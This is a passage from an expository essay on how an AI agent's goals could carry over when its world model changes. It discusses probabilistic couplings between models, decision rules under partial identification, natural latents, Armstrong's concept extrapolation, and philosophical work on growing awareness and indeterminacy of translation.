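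### Actions that nobody has tested

The number of actions an agent needs grows with the size of its models. With 10 old worlds, 100 new ones and every pair permitted, the undisturbed probabilities leave 891 of the correspondence's numbers undetermined. Each action adds at most nine independent equations, so the agent needs at least 99 further actions with sufficiently different effects. Forbidding some pairs reduces the number of actions needed, and a formula that computes the correspondence from a few features could reduce it much further.

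However, the agent may not need to determine every number. If two couplings make the same predictions in the old model's terms for every available action, each action has the same expected value under both, so the choice between them doesn't affect any decision. For example, if every available treatment left coma and frozen in the ratio 4 to 3, the agent would never need to know which of the two was better. Any ambiguity that remains after testing all available actions is harmless as long as no other actions become available.

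This argument is strongest for a thermostat or a factory robot, which has a fixed set of actions. An agent that invents new technology will gain actions that separate worlds that always used to change together. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their own examples of exact transformations would no longer be exact if the detailed model allowed more interventions. In one example, a coarse model of averages is exact when people can set all the detailed causes at once but can't set one by itself. The old model is also least likely to predict new technology correctly, so the agent will have the least evidence when a new ability makes the choice of coupling important.

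### Whether almost any correspondence can pass the test

In the running example, the correspondence has one free number, and a single action determines it. There are so many ways to define a correspondence for a large neural network that passing the test may mean little. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study causal abstractions between networks and simple algorithms. They use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a network's internal activity into new variables, and look for the algorithm's variables among these. They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs always produce different internal activity.

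Their experiments use *interchange interventions*, in which the researchers run a network on one input, replace part of its internal activity with the activity from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. With flexible maps, untrained language models with random weights passed 100% of these checks on a task that requires naming the person who receives something in a sentence, even though the models could not do the task. Earlier researchers had found that, in a different task, the first layer of the network seemed easier to match than later ones, but this difference disappeared with flexible maps.

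A similar problem could arise if an agent's new model is a neural network and its old model is a small set of concepts. With a flexible enough map, the agent could find "alive" and "dead" in almost any part of the network, with the right probabilities and the right response to every tested action. It would have no reason to expect the match to hold for an action it hadn't tested.

Sutter and colleagues confirm that the problem does not arise if the maps are restricted, for instance to linear ones. They also found that as a network trains, simpler maps are enough for a perfect match, so a map's simplicity does seem to reflect something real about the network. But they cite growing evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss. Once more complicated maps are allowed, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

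Philosophers faced this problem long before neural networks became common. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recall early proposals that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping connects the system's states to the computation's. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find, and David Chalmers answered by requiring the system's parts to be causally related in the same way as the computation's parts. Geiger and colleagues show that more than one mapping can still meet this requirement, because any reversible redescription of a causal model gives an exact transformation, provided one also accepts the matching operations as interventions.

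An agent's matching operations cannot be arbitrary, because its motor commands are fixed in advance and it cannot redefine them to make a strange correspondence work. This rules out many redescriptions, but not those that differ only in the results of commands the agent has never tried.

Geiger and colleagues suggest judging a mapping by how well it generalises and predicts. An agent can do this by holding out some actions, as the researchers did when testing COTA. In the running example, the thawing treatment gave values of 0.5 for coma and 0 for frozen. Suppose the agent then considers freezing half of the comatose people, which would change the new model's probabilities to (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). The correspondence predicts a probability of 0.4 for "alive". The old model could predict a different value, so agreement would be evidence for the correspondence.

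However, testing on held-out actions cannot settle every case. A map based on brain activity and one based on prospect of recovery could both fit the trusted matches and predict every tested action equally well. Choosing the simpler map would then determine how much the AI values frozen people, for a reason unrelated to medicine or morality.

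## The case for keeping only the values on which all correspondences agree

An agent can also keep every coupling that fits its evidence, rather than choose one, and rely only on conclusions that hold under all of them. In the running example, active has value 1 under every coupling, so the agent can safely use that value. Coma could have any value from 0 to 0.5 and frozen any value from 0 to 0.67, so the agent treats both as open.

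Econometricians call a quantity *partially identified* if the data and the assumptions confine it to a range that more data of the same kind would not reduce to a single number. Suppose a trial covers 60% of a population and half of its patients recover. Without some assumption about everyone else, the recovery rate for the whole population could be anything from 30% to 70%. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, describes how researchers add assumptions to avoid such ranges, and warns that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained". A cost function and the maximum-entropy rule are both assumptions of this kind. Each produces a single value for frozen people when the evidence supports only a range.

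### Computing the bounds

Since Q1 is fixed, the transferred value V(w1) is linear in the coupling P, and so are the conditions that P must meet. Minimising and maximising V(w1) are therefore both linear programs, and they give the lowest and highest values that any coupling allows. Every value in between is also possible, because a mixture of two couplings is another coupling.

New evidence adds constraints to the program. For instance, the thawing treatment in the previous section adds one equation, which makes the lower and upper bounds both 0.5 for coma and both 0 for frozen. If the program has no solution, some of the evidence must be wrong.

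In small cases we can find the bounds by hand. If two events have probabilities a and b, the probability that both occur is at least max(0, a + b − 1) and at most min(a, b). These limits are called the *Fréchet bounds*. In the running example, setting active aside leaves a probability of 0.7, of which "alive" makes up 0.2 and frozen 0.3. The two can overlap by at most 0.2, the smaller amount, and they may not overlap at all, because 0.2 and 0.3 add up to less than 0.7. So s lies between 0 and 0.2, and the ranges for coma and frozen follow from this.

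The agent knows more than the two ranges show. Since s fixes both values and raising one lowers the other, coma and frozen can't both be worthless or both have their highest values.

This matters when an action affects both groups. The treatment that cures half of the comatose people and half of the frozen ones adds 0.25 under every coupling, so it is worthwhile even if its side effects reduce value by 0.2 on the same scale. An agent that let the two values vary separately would calculate the gain as 0.35 − 0.2 × (value of coma) − 0.15 × (value of frozen). The result could be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.35, so the agent couldn't tell whether the gain outweighed the side effects. To compare two actions, the agent should therefore find the smallest and largest difference between their expected values over all couplings, which takes two more linear programs.

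### Acting on a set of valuations

When couplings disagree about which action is better, the agent needs a rule for choosing an action based on the whole set of couplings. Suppose it can leave everyone as they are, freeze all the comatose people, or thaw all the frozen people into a coma, and nobody has tested any of these actions. The *regret* of an action under a given coupling is how much less value it has than the best available action. All the values change linearly with s, so the extremes occur at s = 0 and s = 0.2.

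| Action | Value at s = 0 | Value at s = 0.2 | Largest regret, if thawing is impossible | Largest regret, if thawing is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Freeze the comatose | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Thaw the frozen | 0.65 | 0.30 | – | 0.47 |

A worst-case rule, also called *maximin*, picks the action whose lowest value is highest. Here that action is to leave everyone alone, which is worth 0.5 under every coupling because every coupling preserves the average value. The rule would choose another action only if that action were worth more than 0.5 under every coupling. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) reports a similar result for the treatment problems it studies, in which maximin rules preserve the status quo regardless of the data.

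Maximin can also lead an agent to make inconsistent choices. Once the agent knows that a particular patient is comatose, leaving the patient alone and freezing the patient both have a worst-case value of 0, so the agent would choose freezing if it saved even a trivial amount. It would thus reject freezing as a general policy but accept it for that patient.

*Minimax regret* picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. If thawing is impossible, the agent freezes the comatose people, because its largest possible regret is then 0.20 instead of 0.27. If it can treat some patients differently from others, it can lower that figure to 0.11 by freezing four sevenths of them. Manski favours this criterion for public policy and compares splitting a population between treatments to an investor's diversification. A split avoids giving everyone the inferior treatment, but in this example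 it guarantees that either four sevenths or three sevenths of the patients receive it.

More strangely, the last column of the table shows that under this rule, the agent stops freezing people and leaves everyone alone when thawing becomes possible. It does not choose to thaw anyone, but having the option reverses its choice between the other two actions.

*Unanimity* ranks one action above another only if the first is at least as good under every coupling and better under at least one. By this rule, none of the three actions in the table ranks above another. *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies* (2015) likewise finds that partly known treatment effects give only a partial ranking of policies, and that how much can be ranked depends on the assumptions and the available policies. The requirement can be very weak. *Decision Theory for Treatment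 Choice Problems with Partial Identification* proves that, in its setting, no decision rule does at least as well as another in every possible case and better in some.

Averaging transferred values over couplings ranks everything, but because those values are linear in P, it is equivalent to choosing the average coupling. For instance, giving every s equal weight is the same as choosing s = 0.1, and the agent would then freeze all the comatose people for an expected gain of 0.03.

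Unanimity seems to best suit an agent that wants to assume nothing beyond its evidence. The agent needs a default for the cases it can't rank, and leaving things as they are is an obvious candidate. With that default, it rejects freezing both as a policy and at the bedside, and a trivial saving doesn't change its decision.

### How much caution leaves undecided

In the running example, unanimity ranks active above both coma and frozen, and leaves only those two unranked. In larger models, it can leave many more worlds unranked. Suppose that any old world may match any new one, and that each new world is less likely than both the best old world and the worst. Then for any two new worlds, one coupling gives the first the highest utility and the second the lowest, and another does the reverse, so the agent cannot rank any of its new worlds against each other. Drawing finer distinctions makes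 each world less likely, so an agent that improves its model this way may end up with fewer usable preferences.

Doing nothing is not always safe either. If s is really 0.2, every comatose person the agent leaves alone loses the benefit of being frozen. A cautious agent with a new medical technology might let people come to harm because it could not show that helping them was an improvement.

Defenders have a good reply when the agent can ask questions, because it can use the set of couplings to find which facts would settle a decision, and often there are few of them. If people tell the agent that being in a coma is better than being frozen, s must be below about 0.086. The value of coma then lies between 0.29 and 0.5, and that of frozen between 0 and 0.29. This one answer ranks all three actions in the table, with thawing first and freezing last, although the exact values remain unknown.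 With hundreds of undetermined numbers, the agent would have to ask many more questions, but only about the numbers that affect its choices. The reply is weaker when the agent must act before anyone can answer, or when people don't know the answer.

### Concepts that any adequate model contains

It would be better to know before a model change that the agent's goal will survive it. A *latent variable* is a part of a model that is not directly observed but helps explain what is. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when an agent, Alice, can be sure that her latent variable is a function of the latents in another agent Bob's model, whatever latents Bob uses. For a change of world model, Alice can stand for the old model and Bob for the new one.

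Their setup involves two observable parts of the world, X1 and X2, and three conditions:

- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X1 and X2.
- *Mediation*: a latent explains everything that connects X1 with X2, so that once we know the latent, X1 tells us nothing more about X2. Both agents' latents must meet this condition.
- *Redundancy*: X1 alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X2 alone. In a photograph of a bicycle, for example, any small patch of the frame reveals its colour.

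A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Suppose instead that some value of a mediator M left two values of a redundant variable R possible. Given that value of M, X1 and X2 are independent, so X1 could indicate one value of R while X2 indicated the other. But X1 and X2 always indicate the same value of R, so M must determine R.

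If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, because hers is redundant and his is a mediator. Without further restrictions on Bob's model, only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, because X1 trivially explains everything that connects it with X2, or he could use X2. For his latent to determine Alice's in both cases, hers must be a function of X1 and also a function of X2, which makes it redundant.

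The theorem also tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof of the approximate version, which we can write as

H(R | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + H(R | X1) + H(R | X2).

The left side is the uncertainty about R that remains once we know M. On the right, the first term measures how far M falls short of mediation, and the other two measure how far R falls short of redundancy.

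Wentworth and Lorell consider someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Every bias is equally likely at the start. The bias is an exact mediator, because the two batches are independent once we know it. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Their theorem includes this error twice, which gives a bound of about 0.12 bits on the uncertainty that remains about the median once we know the bias. The formula above gives a tighter bound of 0.058 bits, because only one of the two redundancy terms is above zero.

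### What this means for a goal

The temperature of a gas is nearly a natural latent. We can estimate it very precisely from any moderately large chunk of the gas at equilibrium. Because molecules move chaotically, the details of two well-separated chunks are roughly independent once we know the temperature. De Blanc's agent had a goal about temperature when it switched to quantum physics. If the quantum model makes the same predictions about two chunks of gas and explains what connects them, its latents must nearly determine the temperature, even if the model contains no atoms of the old kind.

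For such a goal, the agent doesn't need to choose a coupling. Each new world corresponds to one value of the old latent and inherits that value's utility. Because the transfer doesn't blend utilities, it preserves their variance. Programmers can also check whether a latent is natural before anyone knows what the new model will look like, since the check uses only the old model. All the methods for choosing a coupling need both models.

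"Alive" in the running example is not a natural latent, because the new states do not determine it. Suppose both models make the same predictions about two medical instruments, and the person's state accounts for all the correlation between the instruments' readings. Then at least one instrument, used alone, must sometimes fail to show whether the old model would have counted the person as alive. A programmer who found such cases would have known that the goal might not transfer.

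### How often natural latents exist

Exact natural latents are rare. Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists only if X1 and X2 always agree on some feature and are independent once we know that feature. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a post from June 2026, relates this condition to three older measures. The first is the most information that two people can both extract with certainty when one sees only X1 and the other sees only X2. The second is mutual information. The third is the least information that a variable needs to explain all the dependence between X1 and X2. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. Two people who see the same fair coin flip share 1 bit by every measure. If one of them sees an unrelated flip 1% of the time, mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but the first measure falls to zero because neither person can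 be certain what the other saw.

A sequel from July 2026, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, calculates how close one can get when X1 and X2 follow a joint normal distribution. If a latent explains all the dependence between them, someone who sees only one variable remains uncertain about the latent in a way that seeing the other would resolve. This uncertainty grows towards half a bit as the two variables become more alike, and disappears only if they are identical. Leaving some dependence unexplained reduces the uncertainty, but when the variables are nearly identical, the larger of the two errors (the unexplained dependence and the remaining uncertainty) can't fall below about a fifth of a bit.

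How much half a bit of uncertainty matters depends on the goal. The post shows that two long runs of rolls of the same biased die also leave about half a bit, because a second run doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimate. Halving the variance hardly matters for a temperature that one can already measure to many decimal places, but half a bit of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone is alive, means being wrong about one time in nine.

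Some latents explain the observations well but can't be determined exactly from them. In the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a reader gives the example of cold weather, which fogs a mirror and causes goosebumps. Either sign provides nearly all the information about the temperature that the other could, but neither reveals the exact temperature. Both signs might reveal a cruder variable, such as whether it is cold enough for fog. The post announced a proof in 2025 that such a variable always exists, but one step turned out to be invalid.

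Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, gave a computer-checked proof that the best deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the original stochastic latent. Other researchers soon lowered the factor to 96. Even with that improvement, the theorem guarantees a total error below one bit only if the original errors total less than about 0.01 bits. Numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is close to 2, which would make the result far more useful.

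Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, studies factor models, ordinary statistical models that resemble a simple neural network with one hidden layer. Their latent factors remain indeterminate even when one knows how many there are and has fixed their rotation. A programmer therefore can't assume that a goal will transfer just because it refers to a latent in a model that predicts well.

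### Agreement about what to observe

The guarantee also requires the two models to agree about X1 and X2, and a small disagreement can undo it. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. About 50 bits of evidence would turn either agent's beliefs into the other's. Yet the first agent has a nearly exact natural latent containing a million bits, while an empty latent is nearly natural for the second. One remedy is to build the latent by a standard procedure that resamples each observable given the others. This bounds the disagreement, but the post calls the bound mediocre.

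This is a serious weakness for an agent that changes its model because the old one made wrong predictions. However, the models have to agree only about X1 and X2. Programmers could state the goal in terms of observations that the old model predicted well, such as the readings of two thermometers in ordinary conditions. The goal would then be secure in those conditions, though perhaps not in the new situations that prompted the change.

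The two agents must also divide the observations in the same way, and some divisions work much better than others. Wentworth and Lorell recommend comparing two large batches of die rolls instead of many single rolls, because one roll reveals almost nothing about the die's bias, while 500 reveal a good deal.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* allows a more complicated structure, in which different latents explain different groups of observations. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) shows that the agreement theorem for exact natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. When the conditions hold only approximately, *Research directions in condensation* (2026) predicts that a latent in one model will often correspond to a small set of latents in the other. That would be enough to transfer a goal, since the new latents only need to determine the old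 one together. But the survey's worked example is a set of dice, and the survey calls for less artificial examples.

### Whether people value natural latents

Even a perfect theory of natural latents would help only with goals that refer to natural latents. A commenter on *Natural Latents* objects that humans often care about things that typical sensors come nowhere near determining. One example is whether an unresponsive patient is suffering, and another may be whether a frozen person could be revived. If no single source of evidence can answer such a question, the concept involved fails the redundancy condition, however important it is.

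Programmers could replace such a concept with a similar one that is natural, but this is also risky. Suppose they had defined "alive" as having a pulse and breathing. In ordinary conditions either sign can be inferred from the other, so the concept is close to a natural latent and could easily be expressed in the new model. But every frozen person would count as dead under every coupling, so the agent would see no ambiguity to ask anyone about.

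## The case that no formula can choose

The methods described so far assume that the two models, perhaps with some extra evidence, contain enough information to determine what the agent should value, or at least to set limits on it. Armstrong doubts this. He thinks that how an AI's goals should extend to a new model is itself a question about values, which mathematics alone cannot answer.

### Carbon-13

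Armstrong's example is an agent that makes diamonds. During training it has encountered only carbon-12, the most common kind of carbon atom. It has learned that carbon-12 in the form of diamond is good, and that other arrangements of carbon-12 and all other elements are bad. It then gains access to some carbon-13, whose atoms have one more neutron. The agent could treat carbon-13 like carbon-12 or like the other elements, and both policies fit all of its training. Armstrong concludes that the question of what the agent should do has no answer, and that any method that gives one has added an assumption.

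The problem remains even when only one coupling exists. Suppose the old model gives an object a probability of 0.3 of being "diamond" (utility 1) and 0.7 of being "other" (utility 0). In the new model, carbon-12 diamonds can match only "diamond", carbon-13 diamonds can match either old world, and everything else can match only "other". These links contain no cycle, so the probabilities determine the coupling:

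| Carbon-12 diamond | Carbon-13 diamond | Everything else | Value of a carbon-13 diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.700 | 1 |
| 0.295 | 0.010 | 0.695 | 0.5 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.690 | 0 |

Only one correspondence is left here, so adding a cost function or an entropy rule would not change the result. Yet the value of a carbon-13 diamond depends on whether carbon-12 diamonds make up 29% or 30% of objects, and that percentage has no bearing on whether anyone wants carbon-13 diamonds.

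As with the maximum-entropy values, no observation except people's reactions will show the agent that it has extended its goal in the wrong way. This is a reason to keep Armstrong's standard, even though it could seem too strict because every prediction from limited data also needs an assumption.

### Where the missing information could come from

Armstrong thinks simple examples mislead because they leave out the information that would settle a real case. If the agent is making a diamond for a wedding ring, or to earn money for a company, that larger goal determines whether carbon-13 is acceptable. If the agent has other goals, it can look for a way to extend its diamond goal that fits them. For example, an agent that likes beauty might accept carbon-13, while one obsessed with purity might reject it. The agent or its designers may also have *meta-preferences*, preferences about how their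 preferences should extend to new cases.

People usually have much of this information. For example, about 1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, so the diamonds that people have always valued already contain some. In the running example, whoever gave "alive" a utility of 1 presumably cared about what being alive makes possible, such as seeing one's family again. If frozen people can be revived and comatose people never wake up, that concern favours frozen over coma. The old model's two utilities don't include any of these reasons.

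Meta-preferences also permit the use of a formula. A hospital could decide, after discussion, that its agent should use the coupling that minimizes a cost based on prospect of recovery. Armstrong's argument doesn't rule this out. But the hospital's decision would then justify the agent's values, and the formula would only implement that decision.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Armstrong's account of model splintering describes how a goal can come to have several extensions. In one example, a factory handles red, smooth cubes and blue, furry eggs, and an AI's reward is the number of red objects. A better world model then adds shape to the features the AI can use. As long as every red object is also a smooth cube, the AI could count red objects, smooth objects or cubes, or take any weighted average of the three counts, and the reward would be the same. Armstrong calls each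 of these a *refactoring* of the original reward. If a furry red cube arrives, the refactorings no longer all give the same reward.

This definition allows too much, because "count red objects except this one" is also a refactoring. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" refactorings, which have simple definitions, and says that a reward has splintered when its natural refactorings disagree. He admits that these terms are vague, since someone must decide how simple a definition has to be and how much disagreement matters.

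Armstrong calls extending a concept from one model to another *concept extrapolation*, or *value extrapolation* when the concept is a goal. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he explains that a concept may have one clear successor or several. "Temperature" now has a definition in physics, but how hot a day feels is also a successor to the old concept.

The interview describes a method for finding the candidates. Suppose an AI learns to classify images that contain either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but the AI could use any of hundreds of curves and edges. If it later receives unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it learns that the two digits can differ and that these are the features worth distinguishing. Armstrong's team published a similar benchmark of smiling and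 unsmiling faces with the word "happy" or "sad" on them. At first, the word always matches the expression. Once the AI sees images in which they don't match, it should produce one classifier for expressions and another for words. The new data show which features the old concept didn't separate, but not which classifier people want.

Armstrong suggests that the AI should then ask people or act conservatively. One conservative method is to add the logarithms of the candidates' values, so that the AI avoids actions that have a very low value under even one candidate. In the running example, suppose the candidates are the couplings at s = 0 and s = 0.2, and the AI can freeze any share of the comatose people. It would freeze about 31% of them. But if "alive" had utility 2 and "dead" had utility 1, which describes the same preferences, it would freeze about 94%. The logarithm depends on where the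 zero of the utility scale lies, which the old goal does not specify.

Armstrong calls this method a placeholder. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, points out that it fails if the candidate extensions are opposites. Someone who wants a high bank balance could in principle want a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and no action satisfies both extensions after that. Armstrong replies that the AI should ignore such sudden reversals unless there is evidence for them.

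That reply seems reasonable, but it weakens the claim that the carbon-13 question has no answer. Armstrong says in the same interview that a car painted a new colour is obviously still a car. If an extra neutron matters as little to diamonds as paint does to cars, the AI should accept carbon-13. Perhaps the claim should be that the training data alone don't answer the question. Adding a preference for simple extensions does answer it, and most people would be happy to add one. That preference helps less with coma and freezing, where a definition of "alive" based on brain activity and one based on prospect of recovery are both simple.

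### What averages cannot express

Even if people tell the agent that a new distinction matters, there may be no coupling that can represent what they say, because a transferred value is always an average of old utilities. Two new worlds that contain the same proportions of "alive" and "dead" receive the same value, however much they differ in other ways.

For example, the new model might divide active people (0.3) into those in pain (0.1) and those free of pain (0.2). Both groups are compatible only with "alive", so both have value 1 under every coupling. The agent would see no reason to pay for a painkiller. If it relied only on values that all couplings share, it would treat the question of whether relieving pain has value as settled.

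The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of decision allows more freedom. It assigns a probability P and a utility U to *propositions*, such as "this person is active", and not only to complete worlds. If A and B cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The utility of a broad proposition is thus the average of its parts, weighted by probability. If "active" has utility 1, the rule requires only that

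0.1 · U(in pain) + 0.2 · U(free of pain) = 0.3.

Both utilities could be 1, as under a coupling. They could also be 0.4 for people in pain and 1.3 for the others, in which case a painkiller for everyone in pain would raise expected value by 0.09. No coupling can produce 1.3, because it is higher than any old utility. With utilities of 0.4 and 1.3, the old figure of 1 is correct only for the usual mixture of people. If half of all active people were in pain, "active" would have a utility of 0.85.

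Jeffrey's rule can't determine which pair of utilities is right, because it also permits 2.6 for people in pain and 0.2 for the others, which would make the agent cause pain. The rule shows only that the old utility of the whole does not constrain the difference in utility between its parts. Using a coupling means assuming that this difference is zero.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) builds on Jeffrey's theory to prove that, under quite general conditions, pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and each is indifferent between sharing it and fighting over it. On reflection, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Giving the fruit to the arborist and the rind to the baker is better for both than sharing had seemed, and the opposite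 division is worse for both. The old value of sharing lay between the values of these two divisions, as averaging requires. Once the arborist and the baker have drawn the distinction, they can choose the better division. An agent that gave both divisions the old value of sharing would miss this improvement because it would rate them equally.

### Growing awareness

Economists and philosophers study similar changes under the name *growing awareness*. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* distinguishes *refinement*, which splits possibilities a person already had in mind, from *expansion*, which adds new ones. The best-known rule for both is *reverse Bayesianism*, which keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities when new ones are added. Ordinary Bayesian learning does the same for the possibilities that remain after others are ruled out.

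Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive the rule from axioms about choice. In their model, a state specifies what every available act would lead to. Two acts with two possible consequences give four states. If someone discovers a third act, there are eight, and each old state becomes a pair of new ones. The axioms imply that

old probability of s / old probability of t = new probability of s's pair / new probability of t's pair.

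Since the probabilities total 1 before and after, each pair has exactly the probability of the old state it replaces. A coupling requires the same when each new world falls inside one old world. The theorem does not determine how each pair's probability is split between its two members. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add an assumption because the rule does not fully determine the new probabilities.

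Reverse Bayesianism gives even less guidance about values. One of Karni and Vierø's axioms holds preferences among the old consequences fixed. When a new consequence appears, such as syphilis for Europeans after the discovery of the New World, its utility comes from the preferences people have once they know about it. The theory takes those preferences as an input, but an agent in an ontological crisis is still trying to find them.

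*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2016) also allows outcomes to become finer. One of its rules preserves the relative spacing of utilities, but only for outcomes that appear unchanged in both models. In the running example, neither "alive" nor "dead" appears unchanged in the new model, so the rule places no limits on the values of active, coma and frozen.

Even the part of reverse Bayesianism that concerns probabilities is open to doubt. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who wonders whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy in a foreign language, and who then realizes that the language might be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so easy language seems more likely, and the person associates easy language with thrillers. A thriller now seems more probable than before, although the person has only drawn a new distinction. A defender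 could say that this corrects earlier careless reasoning, but Steele and Stefánsson answer that the person could not have made the inference without the new concept. They conclude that there is no general way to separate the beliefs that a new concept affects from those it doesn't.

In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to related counterexamples by Anna Mahtani by separating changes in what a person can think about from the assignment of probabilities. Roussos argues that philosophers need a theory of those changes before they can state a rule for assigning probabilities. Schipper (2025) shows that someone with slight doubts about their original probabilities may appear to break the rule when they become aware of an event.

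If Steele and Stefánsson are right, couplings can fail even for the simplest model changes. Suppose the probability of "thriller" rises from 0.5 to 0.6 when the agent divides it into easy and difficult films. Each new world still falls inside exactly one old world, but no coupling exists, because the two models give thrillers different probabilities. None of this work fills the gap in values. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* takes people's basic values as given and leaves their analysis to others.

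### Indeterminacy of translation

The philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar argument about language in 1960. In his example, a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Pointing at two parts of the rabbit and asking whether they are the same gavagai doesn't help, since the linguist must also translate the word for "same" and can adjust that translation to fit any of these meanings. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could agree with everything speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

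A linguist who only wants to predict what people will say can use any of these translations. An agent can likewise use any of the rival correspondences until it gains an action, such as freezing, that separates the things they distinguish.

Hilary Putnam later extended the problem to reference in general. If we swap the objects that any true theory describes with one another and reinterpret its words to match, every sentence stays true, although the words now refer to different things. The structural methods that could not tell "alive" from "dead" without the compatibility relation failed for a similar reason.

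A common reply is that a word refers to whatever has the right causal connection to its use. Putnam objected that one can reinterpret the word "cause" as well. David Lewis answered that causation itself fixes what a word refers to, whatever anyone's theory says about causation. This answer suits an artificial agent, since shared sensors and actions kept de Blanc's corridor agent from exchanging left with right. But it does not settle the carbon-13 question. The samples that shaped the agent's concept of diamond can be described as carbon or as carbon-12, and their causal connection to the concept is the same under either description.

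Lewis's solution was that some properties are more *natural* than others, because they mark real similarities between things, and that words refer to natural properties where possible. "Rabbit" then refers to rabbits rather than to any of the strange alternatives. Research on natural latents also looks for concepts grounded in the structure of the world, but defines them by probability. Lewis's solution is less useful for carbon-13, since chemists group atoms by element and nuclear physicists often group them by isotope. The meaning of a word also doesn't settle what people should care about. A family could accept that their frozen relative is not "alive" in the most natural sense and still want the relative revived.

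### Rescuing the utility function

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is more optimistic about carrying values over. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* illustrates his view by imagining people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains no real warmth, or they could decide that warmth is this motion and go on valuing it. Yudkowsky recommends the second response. He thinks that, by default, if X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X. As a guide, he suggests asking what we would value if we had grown up knowing the facts.

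The default is very appealing, but Arbital concedes that consistency alone does not require it. People who have stopped valuing warmth are consistent too, and have no reason to start valuing it again. The argument for the default is that anyone still undecided will find it silly to give up everything they value just because those things are made of parts. This is an added assumption, as Armstrong would predict, though a very reasonable one.

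The default works best when the new theory explains exactly what the old thing consisted of. Arbital also considers people who valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fireplaces as a single thing. They might go on valuing both, or discovering that the two are different might change how they feel about one of them, and the article gives no rule for deciding. The running example is harder still, because the people whom the old model classified as "alive" may include some who are frozen, and the agent can't use the default to determine how many.

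The article's most useful suggestion is that when values rest on a mistake, people can go back to the feelings behind those values and apply them to the new facts. People who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric might have concluded that caloric was what mattered. On learning that caloric does not exist, they could return to the feelings about warmth that led them to the theory instead of looking for the nearest substitute. A coupling does not allow this because it takes the old utilities as given. If programmers gave "dead" a utility of 0 because they believed that nobody could come back, matching frozen people with "dead" preserves a judgement that the programmers would now withdraw.

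### Inferring goals from past behaviour

An agent could also look for the purpose behind its old goal in its own past actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers what someone wants from what they do, and one proposal is that an agent in an ontological crisis should apply it to itself. Suppose an agent with ancient Greek ideas about matter has been collecting shiny crystals and then learns quantum physics. It would look for the utility function, stated in quantum terms, that best explains its past behaviour. The agent would then probably behave as before in familiar situations, and the new utility function might also cover situations the old one did not.

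But this moves the difficulty into the model of behaviour. The old agent's false beliefs caused systematic mistakes. To recognise them as mistakes, the behaviour model has to describe, in the new model's terms, the old beliefs and how they relate to goals, which is close to the correspondence the agent was looking for. Suppose the old agent always sent frozen people to be buried. It may have given them no value, or valued them but wrongly believed that they could never recover. The burials are the same in either case, but the agent should revive frozen people only in the second. And if the agent has never handled carbon-13, its past behaviour doesn't show whether it wants any.

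### An agent that never gives up its old model

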